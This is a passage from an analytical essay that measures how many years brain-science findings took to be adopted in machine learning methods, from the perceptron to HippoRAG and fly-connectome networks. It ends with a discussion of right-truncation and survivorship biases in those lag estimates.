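E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

A unit changes state only if this lowers the network's energy, so the energy falls until the network settles. If the connections place the stored memories at low points of energy, a network that starts from a fragment of a memory will tend to settle into the complete memory.

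David Ackley, Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski kept this energy function in the Boltzmann machine of 1985 and made the units random. A unit turns on with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−ΔE/T))

where ΔE is the energy saved by turning on and T sets the amount of randomness. The network can therefore climb out of a poor low point. It learns by strengthening a connection if the two units are on together more often when the network is shown data than when it runs freely.

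The shortest early lag is the three years from the Hopfield network to the Boltzmann machine, and it is also the one that depends most on how the case is classified. Stanford HAI describes the Hopfield network as a model from theoretical neuroscience that inspired the Boltzmann machine. On that reading, the influence is strong because the two share a specific piece of mathematics. But Kuzovkin (2020), in *Understanding Information Processing in Human Brain by Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, treats the Hopfield network as an artificial model that reflects associative memory in the brain. If it was already machine learning in 1982, the Boltzmann machine improved an existing algorithm, and there was no three-year transfer. Gershman gives a third source, the massive parallelism of the brain, but that idea is too general to date.

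The Boltzmann machine did not become a default method either. In 2006, Hinton and others used a restricted form of it to pretrain deep networks layer by layer, but Schmidhuber reports that most contest-winning networks up to 2014 used backpropagation without such pretraining.

### The early lags compared

The table adds convolutional networks and temporal difference learning to these cases. Lags are in years, and a dash means the method never became a default.

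| Method and source | Kind of source | Finding | First use (lag) | Default use (lag) | Influence |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Perceptron, from Hebb's theory of learning | Theory | 1949 | 1958 (9) | 2012 (63) | Strong |
| Rectified units, from inhibition in the visual system | Experiment | 1959 | 1975 (16) | 2012 (53) | Loose |
| Independent component analysis, from redundancy reduction | Theory | 1961 | Early 1990s (about 30) | – | Loose |
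| Convolutional networks, from cells in the visual cortex | Experiment | 1962 | 1980 (18) | 2012 (50) | Strong |
| Boltzmann machine, from the Hopfield network | Theory | 1982 | 1985 (3) | – | Strong |
| Temporal difference learning and dopamine | Experiment | 1997 | 1988 | Not applicable | Reverse |

For the perceptron, default use means using networks that store what they learn in their connections, the part of its design that came from Hebb.

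Some well-known networks of the period do not qualify as transfers from neuroscience. Long short-term memory, a 1997 network that can hold information until it is needed, resembles working memory only in the task it performs, because, as Kuzovkin points out, nobody knows how working memory operates in the brain. The systems that Alexey Ivakhnenko and colleagues developed from 1965, which Schmidhuber suggests may have been the first deep learning systems, grew out of polynomial regression.

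Excluding the reverse case, the lag to first use ranges from 3 to about 30 years, with a median of 16. The median for the three strong cases is 9 years. Dating the perceptron from the all-or-none law would raise the overall median to 18, and accepting Fukushima's 1969 network would lower it to 10. Without the disputed Boltzmann machine, the overall median would be 17.

The typical early finding took one or two decades to reach a learning algorithm, and at least one took less than ten years, so transfer before 2000 was not always slow. This makes it harder to show that the lag has shrunk. A recent lag of eight years would be much shorter than the fifty years usually quoted for convolutional networks, but only one year shorter than Rosenblatt's nine.

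The lag to default use ranges from 50 to 63 years, with a median of 53. These three measurements are not independent, because every brain-inspired component inside neural networks reached default use at about the same time. Each lag is therefore 2012 minus the year of the finding. A component based on a 1990 discovery would have had a lag of 22 years, even if nobody had been quicker to use it.

The 2012 change also had little to do with new brain research. Aimone (2017), in *Exponential scaling of neural algorithms*, attributes much of the success of deep networks to large data sets and faster hardware. Schmidhuber estimates that graphics processors can make training at least 50 times faster.

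### Whether theories moved faster than experiments

The three theories took 3, 9 and about 30 years to reach first use. The two experimental findings in the table took 16 and 18 years, and the all-or-none law, also experimental, took at least 33. This is only weak evidence that theories are adopted faster than experimental findings, since one theory took longer than both experimental findings in the table.

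Some ideas may have reached machine learning sooner because they were stated mathematically, since an engineer can program an equation more easily than a recording. The Hopfield network is the clearest example. Hebb's theory was less mathematical. Rosenblatt complained that Hebb and others who worked closely with biology were far from rigorous, and he had to supply the mathematics himself. Barlow's proposal drew on information theory but still took three decades to reach machine learning.

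McCulloch's experience is better evidence than these averages. He had the central idea by about 1929 but waited thirteen years for a collaborator who could formalise it, and the work then took less than a year. Mathematics alone was not enough, though. Nicolas Rashevsky's group at the University of Chicago had been describing nerve networks with differential equations since the 1930s, and *A theory of steady-state activity in nerve-fiber networks* (Householder, 1941) continued that work. No method in the table has a documented origin in those equations.

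A lag measured from a theory is also shorter than one measured from the observations behind it, because it leaves out the time taken to turn those observations into a mechanism. The all-or-none law took at least eighteen years to become the McCulloch-Pitts model, so measuring the perceptron's lag from that model would miss more than half of the delay.

Some of the theories had also borrowed their mathematics from the fields that later used them. McCulloch said that Alan Turing's idealised computing machine had inspired him and Pitts, and Gershman traces models like Hopfield's to statistical physics. Such theories would have been unusually easy for engineers to read, so their short lags are a poor guide to how long a purely biological discovery takes to reach machine learning.

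### The people who carried the ideas

In several of these cases the same people worked on both the brain and the machine. McCulloch had spent six years at Yale mapping connections in animal brains. He and his colleague Johannes Dusser de Barenne applied strychnine to one patch of cortex and recorded where electrical spikes appeared. Pitts belonged to Rashevsky's group, and a medical student, Jerome Lettvin, introduced him to McCulloch. McCulloch and Pitts's paper appeared in a journal that Rashevsky had founded in 1939 for mathematical biology. Abraham quotes McCulloch as later saying that Rashevsky's defence of mathematical ideas in biology had made publication possible.

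Rosenblatt published the perceptron in *Psychological Review* while working at an aeronautical laboratory with US Navy funding. He was writing a theory of the brain and designing a machine at the same time, so he didn't need anyone else to put Hebb's ideas into engineering terms. Sejnowski, one of the inventors of the Boltzmann machine, was a neuroscientist, and Hinton had studied psychology. Stanford HAI notes more generally that many early AI practitioners knew neuroscience and psychology well.

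This overlap probably shortened the lag to first use, but the community was less close-knit than the Chicago story suggests. Fukushima worked at the Japanese broadcaster NHK's research laboratories, far from the American groups. Stephen Grossberg began modelling the brain with differential equations as a first-year student in 1957, and recalls in *Spiking Neural Models of Neurons and Networks* that he knew of nobody else in the field. He heard of the McCulloch-Pitts neuron only some years later and met McCulloch around 1967, when both were at MIT.

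## Transfers that reached machine learning since 2000

The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest used convolution and a newer idea from research on the visual cortex, called normalisation. Normalisation had taken only twenty years to reach that network, but practitioners dropped the normalisation layer within about three years. Most other brain-inspired methods since 2000 have also found no lasting place in ordinary practice, even when they were first used quickly.

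### Normalisation

A simple cell fires more as the contrast of an image rises, but the response levels off. A second pattern laid over the first can also weaken the response, even if the cell ignores that pattern when it appears alone. David Heeger explained both effects in *Normalization of Cell Responses in Cat Striate Cortex* (1992) by proposing that neighbouring neurons divide each other's responses. Leaving out a scaling constant, the response of cell i is

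Rᵢ = Eᵢ / (σ² + Σ Eⱼ)

Eᵢ is the drive the cell receives from the image, the sum runs over a large group of cells, and σ sets how soon the response levels off.

Kevin Jarrett, Yann LeCun and colleagues put a related step into a convolutional network in 2009 and credited neuroscience models for it, so the lag to first use was seventeen years. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used a simpler version in the 2012 ImageNet network:

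bᵢ = aᵢ / (k + α Σ aⱼ²)^β

Here aᵢ is the output of one feature detector, the sum covers five neighbouring detectors at the same place in the image, and k, α and β are fixed numbers. Krizhevsky and colleagues compared the layer to inhibition between real neurons. The layer reduced the share of images whose correct label was not among the network's top five guesses by 1.2 percentage points. The network beat the runner-up by almost 11 points, so normalisation added to its lead but was not needed to win.

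In 2014 Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman found that the layer did not improve a deeper network but increased its memory use and computing time. A year later Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy found it unnecessary in networks that used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output using its average and spread across a batch of training examples.

Many of today's language models, including Meta's Llama models, divide each value in a layer by the root mean square of all the values in that layer, which is close to Heeger's equation. However, this method grew out of batch normalisation, and its inventors wanted to make training faster and more stable. Under the coding rule, it is a resemblance without evidence of influence, so the original transfer has no date for default use.

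### Replay and the Atari agent

In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that pairs of hippocampal cells that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again during later sleep. DeepMind's Atari agent, which learned to play video games from the screen and the score, similarly stored its recent experiences and trained on random samples of them. An essay in Asterisk magazine describes the 2013 version as partly "a digital echo of hippocampal replay" and as perhaps the high point of optimism about brain-inspired AI.

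Experience replay is a case of reverse flow, like distributional reinforcement learning. Long-Ji Lin proposed it in 1992, two years before Wilson and McNaughton's paper. He argued on practical grounds that learning from each of a robot's experiences only once is wasteful, since they can be rare or costly. DeepMind credited Lin for the technique in its 2013 paper and called it biologically inspired only in the longer 2015 paper. Pairing the 1994 recordings with the 2013 agent would give a false lag of nineteen years.

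Replay caused much of the agent's success. The 2013 version beat earlier learning methods on six of seven games, and the 2015 version reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games. When Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues removed replay but kept the rest of the 2015 agent, its score on the game Breakout fell from about 317 to 10. Replay also stabilizes training by breaking up long runs of nearly identical frames, a benefit that can be explained without reference to the hippocampus.

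Neuroscience may still have encouraged DeepMind to take up replay, an old algorithm that others had neglected. The coding rule records only where a method came from, so it misses influence on the decision to revive one. Replay remains standard in agents that learn from stored experience, but the usual reinforcement learning methods for language models rely mainly on answers the current model has just produced.

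### Elastic weight consolidation

When a mouse learns, its neurons grow new spines, small bumps where many synapses sit. Guang Yang, Feng Pan and Wen-Biao Gan reported in 2009 that a small fraction of these spines survive for months. In 2015 Joseph Cichon and Gan found that different movement tasks cause changes on different branches of the same neurons, which may prevent one task from overwriting another.

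James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind cited both papers in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017), which introduced elastic weight consolidation. When a network that has learned task A trains on task B, the method minimises

L = L_B + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ* is its value after task A. Fᵢ estimates how much task A depends on that weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its value after task A, more strongly for weights that task A depends on more.

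The lag is eight years counted from the 2009 paper, which already contains the part that the algorithm uses, and two years counted from the 2015 paper. Either figure could be a year shorter because a preprint appeared in December 2016. The influence is strong because the idea of protecting selected connections follows the mouse experiments. But Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived the formula from Bayesian statistics, and someone who gives that derivation more weight could call the influence loose.

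Kirkpatrick and colleagues showed that a single network using elastic weight consolidation could learn ten Atari games in turn and keep much of its skill, although it scored below ten separate networks. In an independent test, Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias (2019) taught networks to recognise handwritten digits two at a time, then tested them on all ten. Networks using elastic weight consolidation scored about 20%, the same as a network with no protection against forgetting, because they recognised only the last pair. Networks that also trained on generated examples of earlier digits scored about 91%. When the networks were told which pair each digit belonged to, those using elastic weight consolidation scored almost 99%.

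The method has not become a default. *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models still forget old knowledge when trained on new data. Commercial systems usually avoid this by leaving the weights unchanged and having the model look up new information in a collection of documents.

### Fly-inspired search and grid cells

Search engines for images or songs often find similar items quickly by giving each item a short tag, called a hash, so that similar items get similar tags. In *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem* (2017), Sanjoy Dasgupta, Charles Stevens and Saket Navlakha copied the way a fruit fly tags smells. In the fly, about 50 types of input neuron feed 2,000 Kenyon cells, each of which samples about six inputs, apparently at random. An inhibitory neuron then silences all but the most active 5%, and the cells still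 firing form the tag.

Ordinary hashing compresses the data, whereas the fly expands it fortyfold and then keeps only the few strongest responses. On three standard data sets, the fly's method found similar items more accurately than classic hashing with random projections. For the shortest hashes of handwritten digits, its average precision was almost three times as high. Most of the gain came from the expansion and from keeping only the strongest responses, while sampling only a few inputs mainly saved computation.

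Sophie Caron and colleagues had reported the random wiring in 2013, so the lag was four years. But recordings from locusts had shown sparse firing in the same kind of cell by 2002, which would make the lag fifteen years for one of the useful parts. The influence is strong whichever date is used. However, Dasgupta and colleagues compared their method with a fairly weak baseline, since classic hashing does not adapt to the data. Large search systems in 2026 mostly use learned vectors and a graph that links each item to its neighbours.

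Grid cells took longer to reach machine learning, about 13 years. Torkel Hafting, Edvard and May-Britt Moser and colleagues discovered them in rats in 2005. Each grid cell fires at many places, which form a triangular grid across the floor. In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to track a simulated rat's position from its speed and turns. The network had to predict the activity of simulated head-direction cells and place cells, which fire at particular locations. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like patterns.

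Banino and colleagues then connected this network to an agent that learned to find goals in virtual mazes. The agent beat versions without the grid network and took shortcuts when new doors opened. Silencing the grid-like units hurt its performance more than silencing other units did, which is good evidence that the grid-like units were useful. But in 2022, Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained thousands of similar networks and found that grid patterns appeared only with particular choices of training target. This suggests that knowledge of the biology had entered partly through the design of the targets.

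Thirteen years passed between the discovery of grid cells and this agent. DeepMind tested the agent in its own mazes, not on an accepted test, so the entry for competitive use is blank. No leading system is known to contain a grid-cell module, but the leading developers publish little about their designs, so such judgements rest on public models and papers.

### Attention and the transformer

People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, so they have to choose where to look. In 1985 Christof Koch and Shimon Ullman proposed that the brain combines features such as colour and movement into a map of how conspicuous each place is, then attends to the most conspicuous one. Laurent Itti, Koch and Ernst Niebur turned the proposal into a working computer model in 1998.

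In 2010 Hugo Larochelle and Hinton wrote a learning algorithm that recognised shapes by combining several small glimpses of an image. They took only the general idea of shifting one's gaze from neuroscience, not a particular circuit. The lag was 25 years from Koch and Ullman's theory, or 12 from the 1998 model. By 2014 Jimmy Ba and colleagues had a glimpse network that read house numbers more accurately than the best convolutional networks, but most image models still process the whole picture.

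Attention in language models began with a problem in translation. Early neural translators squeezed a whole sentence into one list of numbers and did badly on long sentences. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the translator look back at every source word in 2014 and give each a weight. On a standard English–French test, this raised the score from about 18 to 27 on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with human translations. The transformer of 2017 dropped the recurrent network and kept the weighting:

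Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The model computes a query, a key and a value for each word, and these are the rows of Q, K and V. The product QKᵀ measures how well each query matches each key, and d is the length of a key. The softmax function turns the matches into weights that add up to one for each word. The output for each word is the weighted average of the values.

The Transmitter disputes even the loose link to attention in the brain that Zador and colleagues accept. It argues that the formula measures relationships between words, whereas neuroscientists use "attention" to mean the selective control of processing by expectation or will. The formula also multiplies two sets of activity, which would be hard for neurons to do. These are good reasons to doubt that the formula resembles attention in the brain, but they don't show whether neuroscience influenced it.

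The history of attention is more decisive. Bahdanau and colleagues presented their method as a way to align words in two languages. In 2024, Bahdanau recalled that the idea came from translation exercises at school, where his eyes moved back and forth between the two texts. He also said that Bengio suggested the word "attention" late in the writing. Although this account came years afterwards, it agrees with the paper. Looking back at a text is also everyday behaviour, not a finding about the brain. On this evidence, attention, the transformer's central mechanism, gets the grade "none", although it is the only method here that every leading language model is known or believed to use.

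### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The best-known brain-inspired model of 2025 has also had the most thorough independent tests. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, cite a 2014 paper by John Murray and colleagues, who found that activity changes more slowly in higher areas of the primate cortex than in lower ones. Their model (HRM) has a fast module L and a slow module H. For an input x it repeats

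L ← f_L(L, H, x)

several times, and then updates the slow module once:

H ← f_H(H, L)

The cycle then starts again. An outer loop feeds the result back through the whole model up to sixteen times, and the model learns from its error after each round.

HRM, which has 27 million weights and was trained on about 1,000 tasks, solved 40.3% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test in which a program must infer a rule from a few coloured grids. OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5%. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, then ran HRM on hidden puzzles. Its report, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, gives HRM's score as 32% on those puzzles and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

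ARC Prize also replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and left the rest of the system unchanged. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned it. The outer loop mattered far more. A single extra round of refinement during training added 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled the score. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (*Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, 2026) point out that HRM used more computation than the transformer. If anything, the five-point gap therefore overstates the value of the two-speed design.

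Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, rebuilt HRM without any appeal to biology. The Tiny Recursive Model uses one small network where HRM has two. It solved 87% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with HRM's 55%, and 45% of ARC-AGI-1, compared with 40%. Giving it two separate networks lowered its Sudoku score to 82%. The model retains some of HRM's fast and slow updating, since it revises a working state six times for each revision of its answer, but Jolicoeur-Martineau explains the two states as scratch work and a draft solution.

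Even that division may be unnecessary. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared HRM with recurrent transformers that keep a single state. One of these solved slightly more Sudoku puzzles than HRM, while networks that did not repeatedly refine their answers did much worse. HRM's modules also did not keep their roles as planner and worker. The slow module held the developing solution in Sudoku, but the fast module held the path in mazes. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) and *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) also play down the hierarchy, but they rely on earlier ablations rather than testing it separately.

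Neuroscience might still deserve credit for the outer loop, because Wang and colleagues relate it to feedback connections and to brain rhythms that control when learning occurs. However, ARC Prize notes that the loop is similar to the Universal Transformer, a 2018 design that refined its answer in a loop and learned when to stop. Wang and colleagues cite that design and a 1995 recurrent network that worked at several timescales, nineteen years before Murray's paper. The influence is therefore loose, with a lag of eleven years.

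Wang and colleagues give another argument for the connection to the brain. After training, activity in the slow module varied along about three times as many dimensions as activity in the fast one. The ratio between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex is similar, about 2.25. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation. The similarity also can't explain why the model works, because simpler models without the two modules work at least as well.

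HRM was not competitive on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize judged its score impressive for a model of its size but below the state of the art. The published version can only attempt puzzles whose identifiers it saw in training, so it is unsuitable as a general model.

### Memory systems modelled on the hippocampus

Timothy Teyler and Pascal DiScenna proposed in 1986 that the hippocampus works like an index. Memories stay in the neocortex, and the hippocampus stores links between their parts. A fragment of an experience can then bring back the whole, and the brain can add a memory by changing only the index. *HippoRAG* (2024) applies this theory to language models that look up documents.

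A language model breaks each document into short statements, such as who founded which company, and joins them into a graph. When a question arrives, the system finds the matching points in the graph, spreads a score from them along the links, and retrieves the passages with the highest scores. This helps with questions whose answers combine facts from several documents. In the design, the language model corresponds to the neocortex, the graph to the hippocampus, and a program that matches similar phrases to the region between them.

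The lag to first use was 38 years, longer than for any method in the pre-2000 table. The influence is strong, since the division into three parts follows the theory, but the method for spreading the scores comes from Personalised PageRank, a 2002 variant of an algorithm for ranking web pages.

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues found that the original HippoRAG, like other systems that add such structures, performed worse than the best ordinary search by meaning. Their revised version, HippoRAG 2, puts whole passages into the graph and uses a language model to discard irrelevant statements. It beat the best ordinary search by an average of seven points on questions that require several facts, and did no worse on simple ones. The tests were established ones, so 2025 can count as the year of competitive use, although the system's designers ran the comparison.

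It isn't clear that the hippocampal idea caused HippoRAG's gain. *The Interference Gap* (2026) measured how much similar but wrong items disturb retrieval, and found HippoRAG about as resistant to this interference as people are. But HippoRAG combines a sparse index inspired by the hippocampus with a graph search that works for reasons unrelated to the brain. *The Interference Gap* recommends comparing HippoRAG with GraphRAG, which also uses a graph but has no basis in neuroscience.

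In *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of memory for long group conversations, GraphRAG answered only 12% of the questions that required several facts. BM25, a keyword search method from the 1990s, answered 40%. A graph alone is evidently not enough. But GraphRAG is a poor control for the hippocampal idea because, unlike HippoRAG, it also relies on summaries written by a language model, which can introduce errors. A better control would keep HippoRAG's graph and change only how it builds and searches the index.

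Results on the same test give little reason to expect such systems to become standard soon. BM25, a simple search method, averaged 43% overall, matching or beating most of the specialised memory systems, and the best system reached 46%. The test included only questions that an ordinary retrieval program had failed on, which should have put simple search at a disadvantage.

### Networks wired like a fly's brain

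In 2023, Michael Winding and colleagues published the connectome of a fruit fly larva's brain, a complete map of its connections. Two years later, *Biological Processing Units* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) used it as a fixed network for classifying images and playing chess. This is the shortest lag among the later cases, and the influence is strong because the designers copied the wiring itself.

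It is hard to tell whether the fly's particular wiring helps. A network with the same number of randomly placed connections is a weak comparison because it lacks the fly brain's mix of neurons with very many connections and neurons with few. A better control randomly swaps the ends of the fly's connections while keeping the number into and out of each neuron the same.

Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, tried both controls on a network based on the adult fly's visual system. At first the fly's wiring seemed much better at detecting the direction of a moving edge, with an error of 0.51 after five training steps, compared with 0.70 for random wiring. But both networks had started from weights already trained on the fly's wiring. When both started from the same random weights, the advantage in error disappeared.

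Dhiman's stricter control gave the same result, but it is limited evidence because at least two thirds of the original wiring remained. The 250,000 swaps each changed two of the network's 1.5 million connections. Training also lasted only five or ten steps, which is too short to show much about what either network could eventually learn.

Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, scrambled the wiring much more thoroughly, leaving less than 1% of the original connections. They used a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections, and trained one weight per connection. On additions with answers up to 100, the fly's wiring got 93% of new problems right, while the scrambled versions got 68%. On a second task, matching descriptions to the order of simulated touches on a fly's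 legs, the fly's wiring scored 62% and the scrambled versions scored 44%.

This is the best evidence that the arrangement of a real brain can help with tasks the animal never faced. The advantage held for all four ways of connecting the language inputs and outputs, and the fly's wiring also beat all twenty further scrambled versions. But the designers made the controls themselves, and the addition scores varied a lot, with one of the four fly-wired networks reaching only 79%. Cho and colleagues also tested a conventional, fully connected network with about as many weights, but it scored 9% on the language task, below the 17% expected by chance, so beating it is weak evidence for the fly's wiring.

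The two tasks are also far easier than anything leading systems do. Engineers may not need the map if a simpler property explains the advantage. One candidate is the share of connections that run alongside one in the opposite direction, which is 30% in the fly and about 0.5% in the scrambled versions. Cho and colleagues suggest controls that preserve these two-way links.

A network based more loosely on fly anatomy comes closer to ordinary practice. Li, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision*, built it with features of the fly's visual system, such as parallel channels for light and dark. Its best version classified 66.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly with 3.7 million weights. ResNet18, a convolutional network from 2015, got 69.3% with 11.7 million. The fly-inspired design saves weights but not computation, since a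 version of the same size needed about four times as many calculations per image as ResNet18. ResNet18 is also far from the best image model of 2026, so the fly-inspired network is not competitive.

### The later lags compared

The table adds a column for competitive use, and a dash means the method has not reached that stage.

| Method and source | Kind of source | Finding | First use (lag) | Competitive use (lag) | Default use | Influence |
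|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Response normalisation, from division between cortical cells | Theory | 1992 | 2009 (17) | 2012 (20) | – | Strong |
| Glimpse networks, from visual attention | Theory | 1985 | 2010 (25) | 2014 (29) | – | Loose |
| Elastic weight consolidation, from lasting spines | Experiment | 2009 | 2017 (8) | – | – | Strong |
| Fly-inspired search, from the odour circuit | Experiment | 2013 | 2017 (4) | – | – | Strong |
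| Navigation agent, from grid cells | Experiment | 2005 | 2018 (13) | – | – | Strong |
| HippoRAG, from hippocampal indexing | Theory | 1986 | 2024 (38) | 2025 (39) | – | Strong |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model, from cortical timescales | Experiment | 2014 | 2025 (11) | – | – | Loose |
| Connectome networks, from the larval fly's wiring | Experiment | 2023 | 2025 (2) | – | – | Strong |
| Experience replay and hippocampal replay | Experiment | 1994 | 1992 | Not applicable | Not applicable | Reverse |

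Excluding the reverse case, the median lag to first use is 12 years, compared with 16 for methods that appeared before 2000. For strong cases alone, it is 10.5 years, compared with 9 for the earlier ones. Dating fly-inspired search from 2002 would raise the 12-year median to 14. With so few cases, these differences are too small to show that the lag has changed.

Sorting by the date of the finding instead moves normalisation, visual attention and hippocampal indexing into the older group. That group's median lag becomes 17.5 years, compared with 8 for the five findings made since 2000. The difference may not reflect a real acceleration, because no finding made since 2000 could yet have a lag as long as HippoRAG's 38 years.

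Whether a finding came from theory or experiment matters less than the early cases suggested. Before 2000, two of the three theories reached machine learning faster than any experiment. Since then, all three theories have taken longer than any of the five experiments. But these theories are also the three oldest findings, so age could explain the whole difference.

The lag from discovery to competitive use does not appear to have shrunk. The three lags are 20, 29 and 39 years, compared with 27 for convolutional networks. Elastic weight consolidation is arguably a fourth case, with a lag of eight years, because it beat the simple alternatives available in 2017, but it had few serious competitors then.

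The lag to first use may have shrunk, but fewer transfers have become defaults. Three of the five early ones did so, after 50 years or more, whereas none of the eight later ones has. The more recent methods have had little time, but normalisation had enough and was replaced by a method from outside neuroscience. If the transformer's attention were credited to neuroscience, the lag from Koch and Ullman's theory would be 32 years, and if its normalisation were credited to Heeger, the lag would be 25. Both would be much shorter than the median of 53 for the early transfers, but these two links have the least evidence of influence. Both lags would also end in 2017, when the transformer appeared, just as the early lags all end with the ImageNet victory of 2012.

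## Correcting for findings not yet adopted, for survivorship and for small numbers

Brain findings published before 2000 took a median of 17.5 years to be first used in an algorithm, and those published since took 8. A gap of that size can appear even if engineers are no quicker than they used to be, because the list includes only findings that have been adopted, and recent findings with long lags have not been adopted yet. Statisticians call this bias right truncation. Epidemiologists face it early in every epidemic and have developed ways to correct for it.

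### How an unchanged lag can seem to fall

Suppose engineers eventually use every finding about the brain, and each lag is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40 years, whatever the year of the finding. A list of transfers compiled in 2026 would include all the findings from 1980, which have had 46 years to be used, and their mean lag would be 20 years. The findings from 2010 have had only 16 years, so the list would include only the 40% with lags of 16 years or less, and their mean lag would be 8 years.

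| Year of finding | Age in 2026 | Share already in use | Mean lag on the list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1980 | 46 | 100% | 20 |
| 1990 | 36 | 90% | 18 |
| 2000 | 26 | 65% | 13 |
| 2010 | 16 | 40% | 8 |
| 2020 | 6 | 15% | 3 |

Anyone who plotted the last column would see a steep decline in the lag, although nothing has changed.

The thirteen known transfers fit this constant-lag example closely. Given the ages of the eight findings made before 2000, the example predicts a mean lag to first use of 19.6 years, and the actual mean is 19.5. For the five findings made since 2000, it predicts 6.6 years, and the actual mean is 7.6. Truncation alone could account for the difference between the two groups. The lag may still have changed, since the range of 0 to 40 years was arbitrary and thirteen cases would fit many other patterns. But the drop from 17.5 to 8 years is not evidence of a speed-up.

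The bias can be just as large in real epidemics. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, studied 304 people who had died with COVID-19 by 5 April 2020, on average 7.1 days after their symptoms began. Correcting for truncation with one common statistical model raised the estimated average to between 19 and 36 days, depending on the method. Most of the patients had fallen ill only in the second half of March, so the data did not yet include people infected at the same time who would die more slowly. The correction is sometimes much smaller. In *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks*, it raises the average time from infection with COVID-19 to symptoms from 3.5 to 4.7 days.

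Truncation matters less late in an outbreak, when most cases are old enough to be complete. However, *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* warns that it can still distort an analysis that uses time as a predictor, because early cases are nearly complete and recent ones are not. A comparison of lags between two eras also uses time as a predictor.

### How the same lag can seem to rise

Grouping transfers by year of adoption avoids this problem but creates another at the start of the record. Suppose neuroscientists began producing usable findings in 1943 and have continued at a steady rate, with lags still spread evenly over 0 to 40 years. In 1958 the oldest finding was 15 years old, so that year's adoptions had a mean lag of 7.5 years. The mean rises until 1983, when the oldest findings are 40 years old, and then stays at 20 years. Someone comparing the adoptions of 1958 with those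 of 2020 would conclude that the lag had more than doubled.

This bias makes any speed-up look smaller than it is. Among the thirteen transfers, the median lag falls from 16 years for those first used before 2000 to 12 years for those first used since, and the true fall could be larger.

Growth in neuroscience has the opposite effect. If researchers publish more findings every year, most of the findings available to engineers are recent, so the mean lag among adoptions is shorter. In the constant-lag example, growth of 5% a year would reduce that mean from 20 years to about 14, although no finding would be adopted any sooner. The eight transfers since 2000 have a mean lag of just under 15 years, which growth of roughly 5% a year could also explain.

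A longer list of adoptions would not settle the matter. Seaman and colleagues consider first events that grow exponentially at a rate λ, which here would be the findings. Among adoptions in a given year, growth multiplies the frequency of each lag t by

e^(−λt)

If the supply of findings grows at a rate λ, long lags become rarer in the data, just as they would if engineers had become quicker. If the lags follow a gamma distribution, a standard model for waiting times with its own rate of decline θ, an analyst can estimate only the sum θ + λ from the data, and needs a separate estimate of λ to find θ. This is a form of what epidemiologists call dynamical bias. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* lists dynamical bias, censoring and right truncation as the three main biases in data on delays.

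### Findings that never reach machine learning

A list of transfers omits findings that engineers will never use, so judging the lag from it introduces survivorship bias. Medicine shows how much this bias can matter, because researchers there have measured the delay from laboratory to clinic both forward from discoveries and backward from treatments in use.

Science-Based Medicine's *the life cycle of translational research* describes a 2008 study that included only treatments reported to be effective in at least one very highly cited study. Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues traced each treatment back to its first description in a journal or patent. The median lag was 24 years, and the middle half of the lags ran from 14 to 44 years.

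An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), worked forwards from the discoveries. It followed 101 laboratory papers from 1979 to 1983 that clearly promised a new treatment or means of prevention. By October 2002, 27 of the technologies had been tested in a randomised trial, and 19 had a favourable result in at least one. Five were licensed, and only one was in extensive use.

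Somebody who applied the 24-year median to those 101 promising findings would have expected between a quarter and a half of them to succeed within about two decades, but only 5% reached licensed use. The comparison is not exact, since one study ended at a highly cited paper and the other at a licence. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question*, found 23 papers that measured such lags in medicine, but few were comparable because they used different measures and different points in time. Even so, the different endpoints are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

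Survivorship can also create a false trend. Suppose engineers used 30 of every 100 early findings, many of them only after decades, but now abandon any idea that does not work within ten years. Recent lags would be shorter even though no finding was adopted faster, and engineers would be using fewer findings.

The early transfers in this comparison are also the famous ones, while the recent ones include the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the fly connectome networks, which appeared only last year and may be forgotten in twenty years. Engineers probably made similar attempts in the 1960s that no history mentions. If many of those attempts came soon after the discoveries they drew on and then failed, the known cases make early transfer look slower than it was.

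### A candidate list that includes the failures

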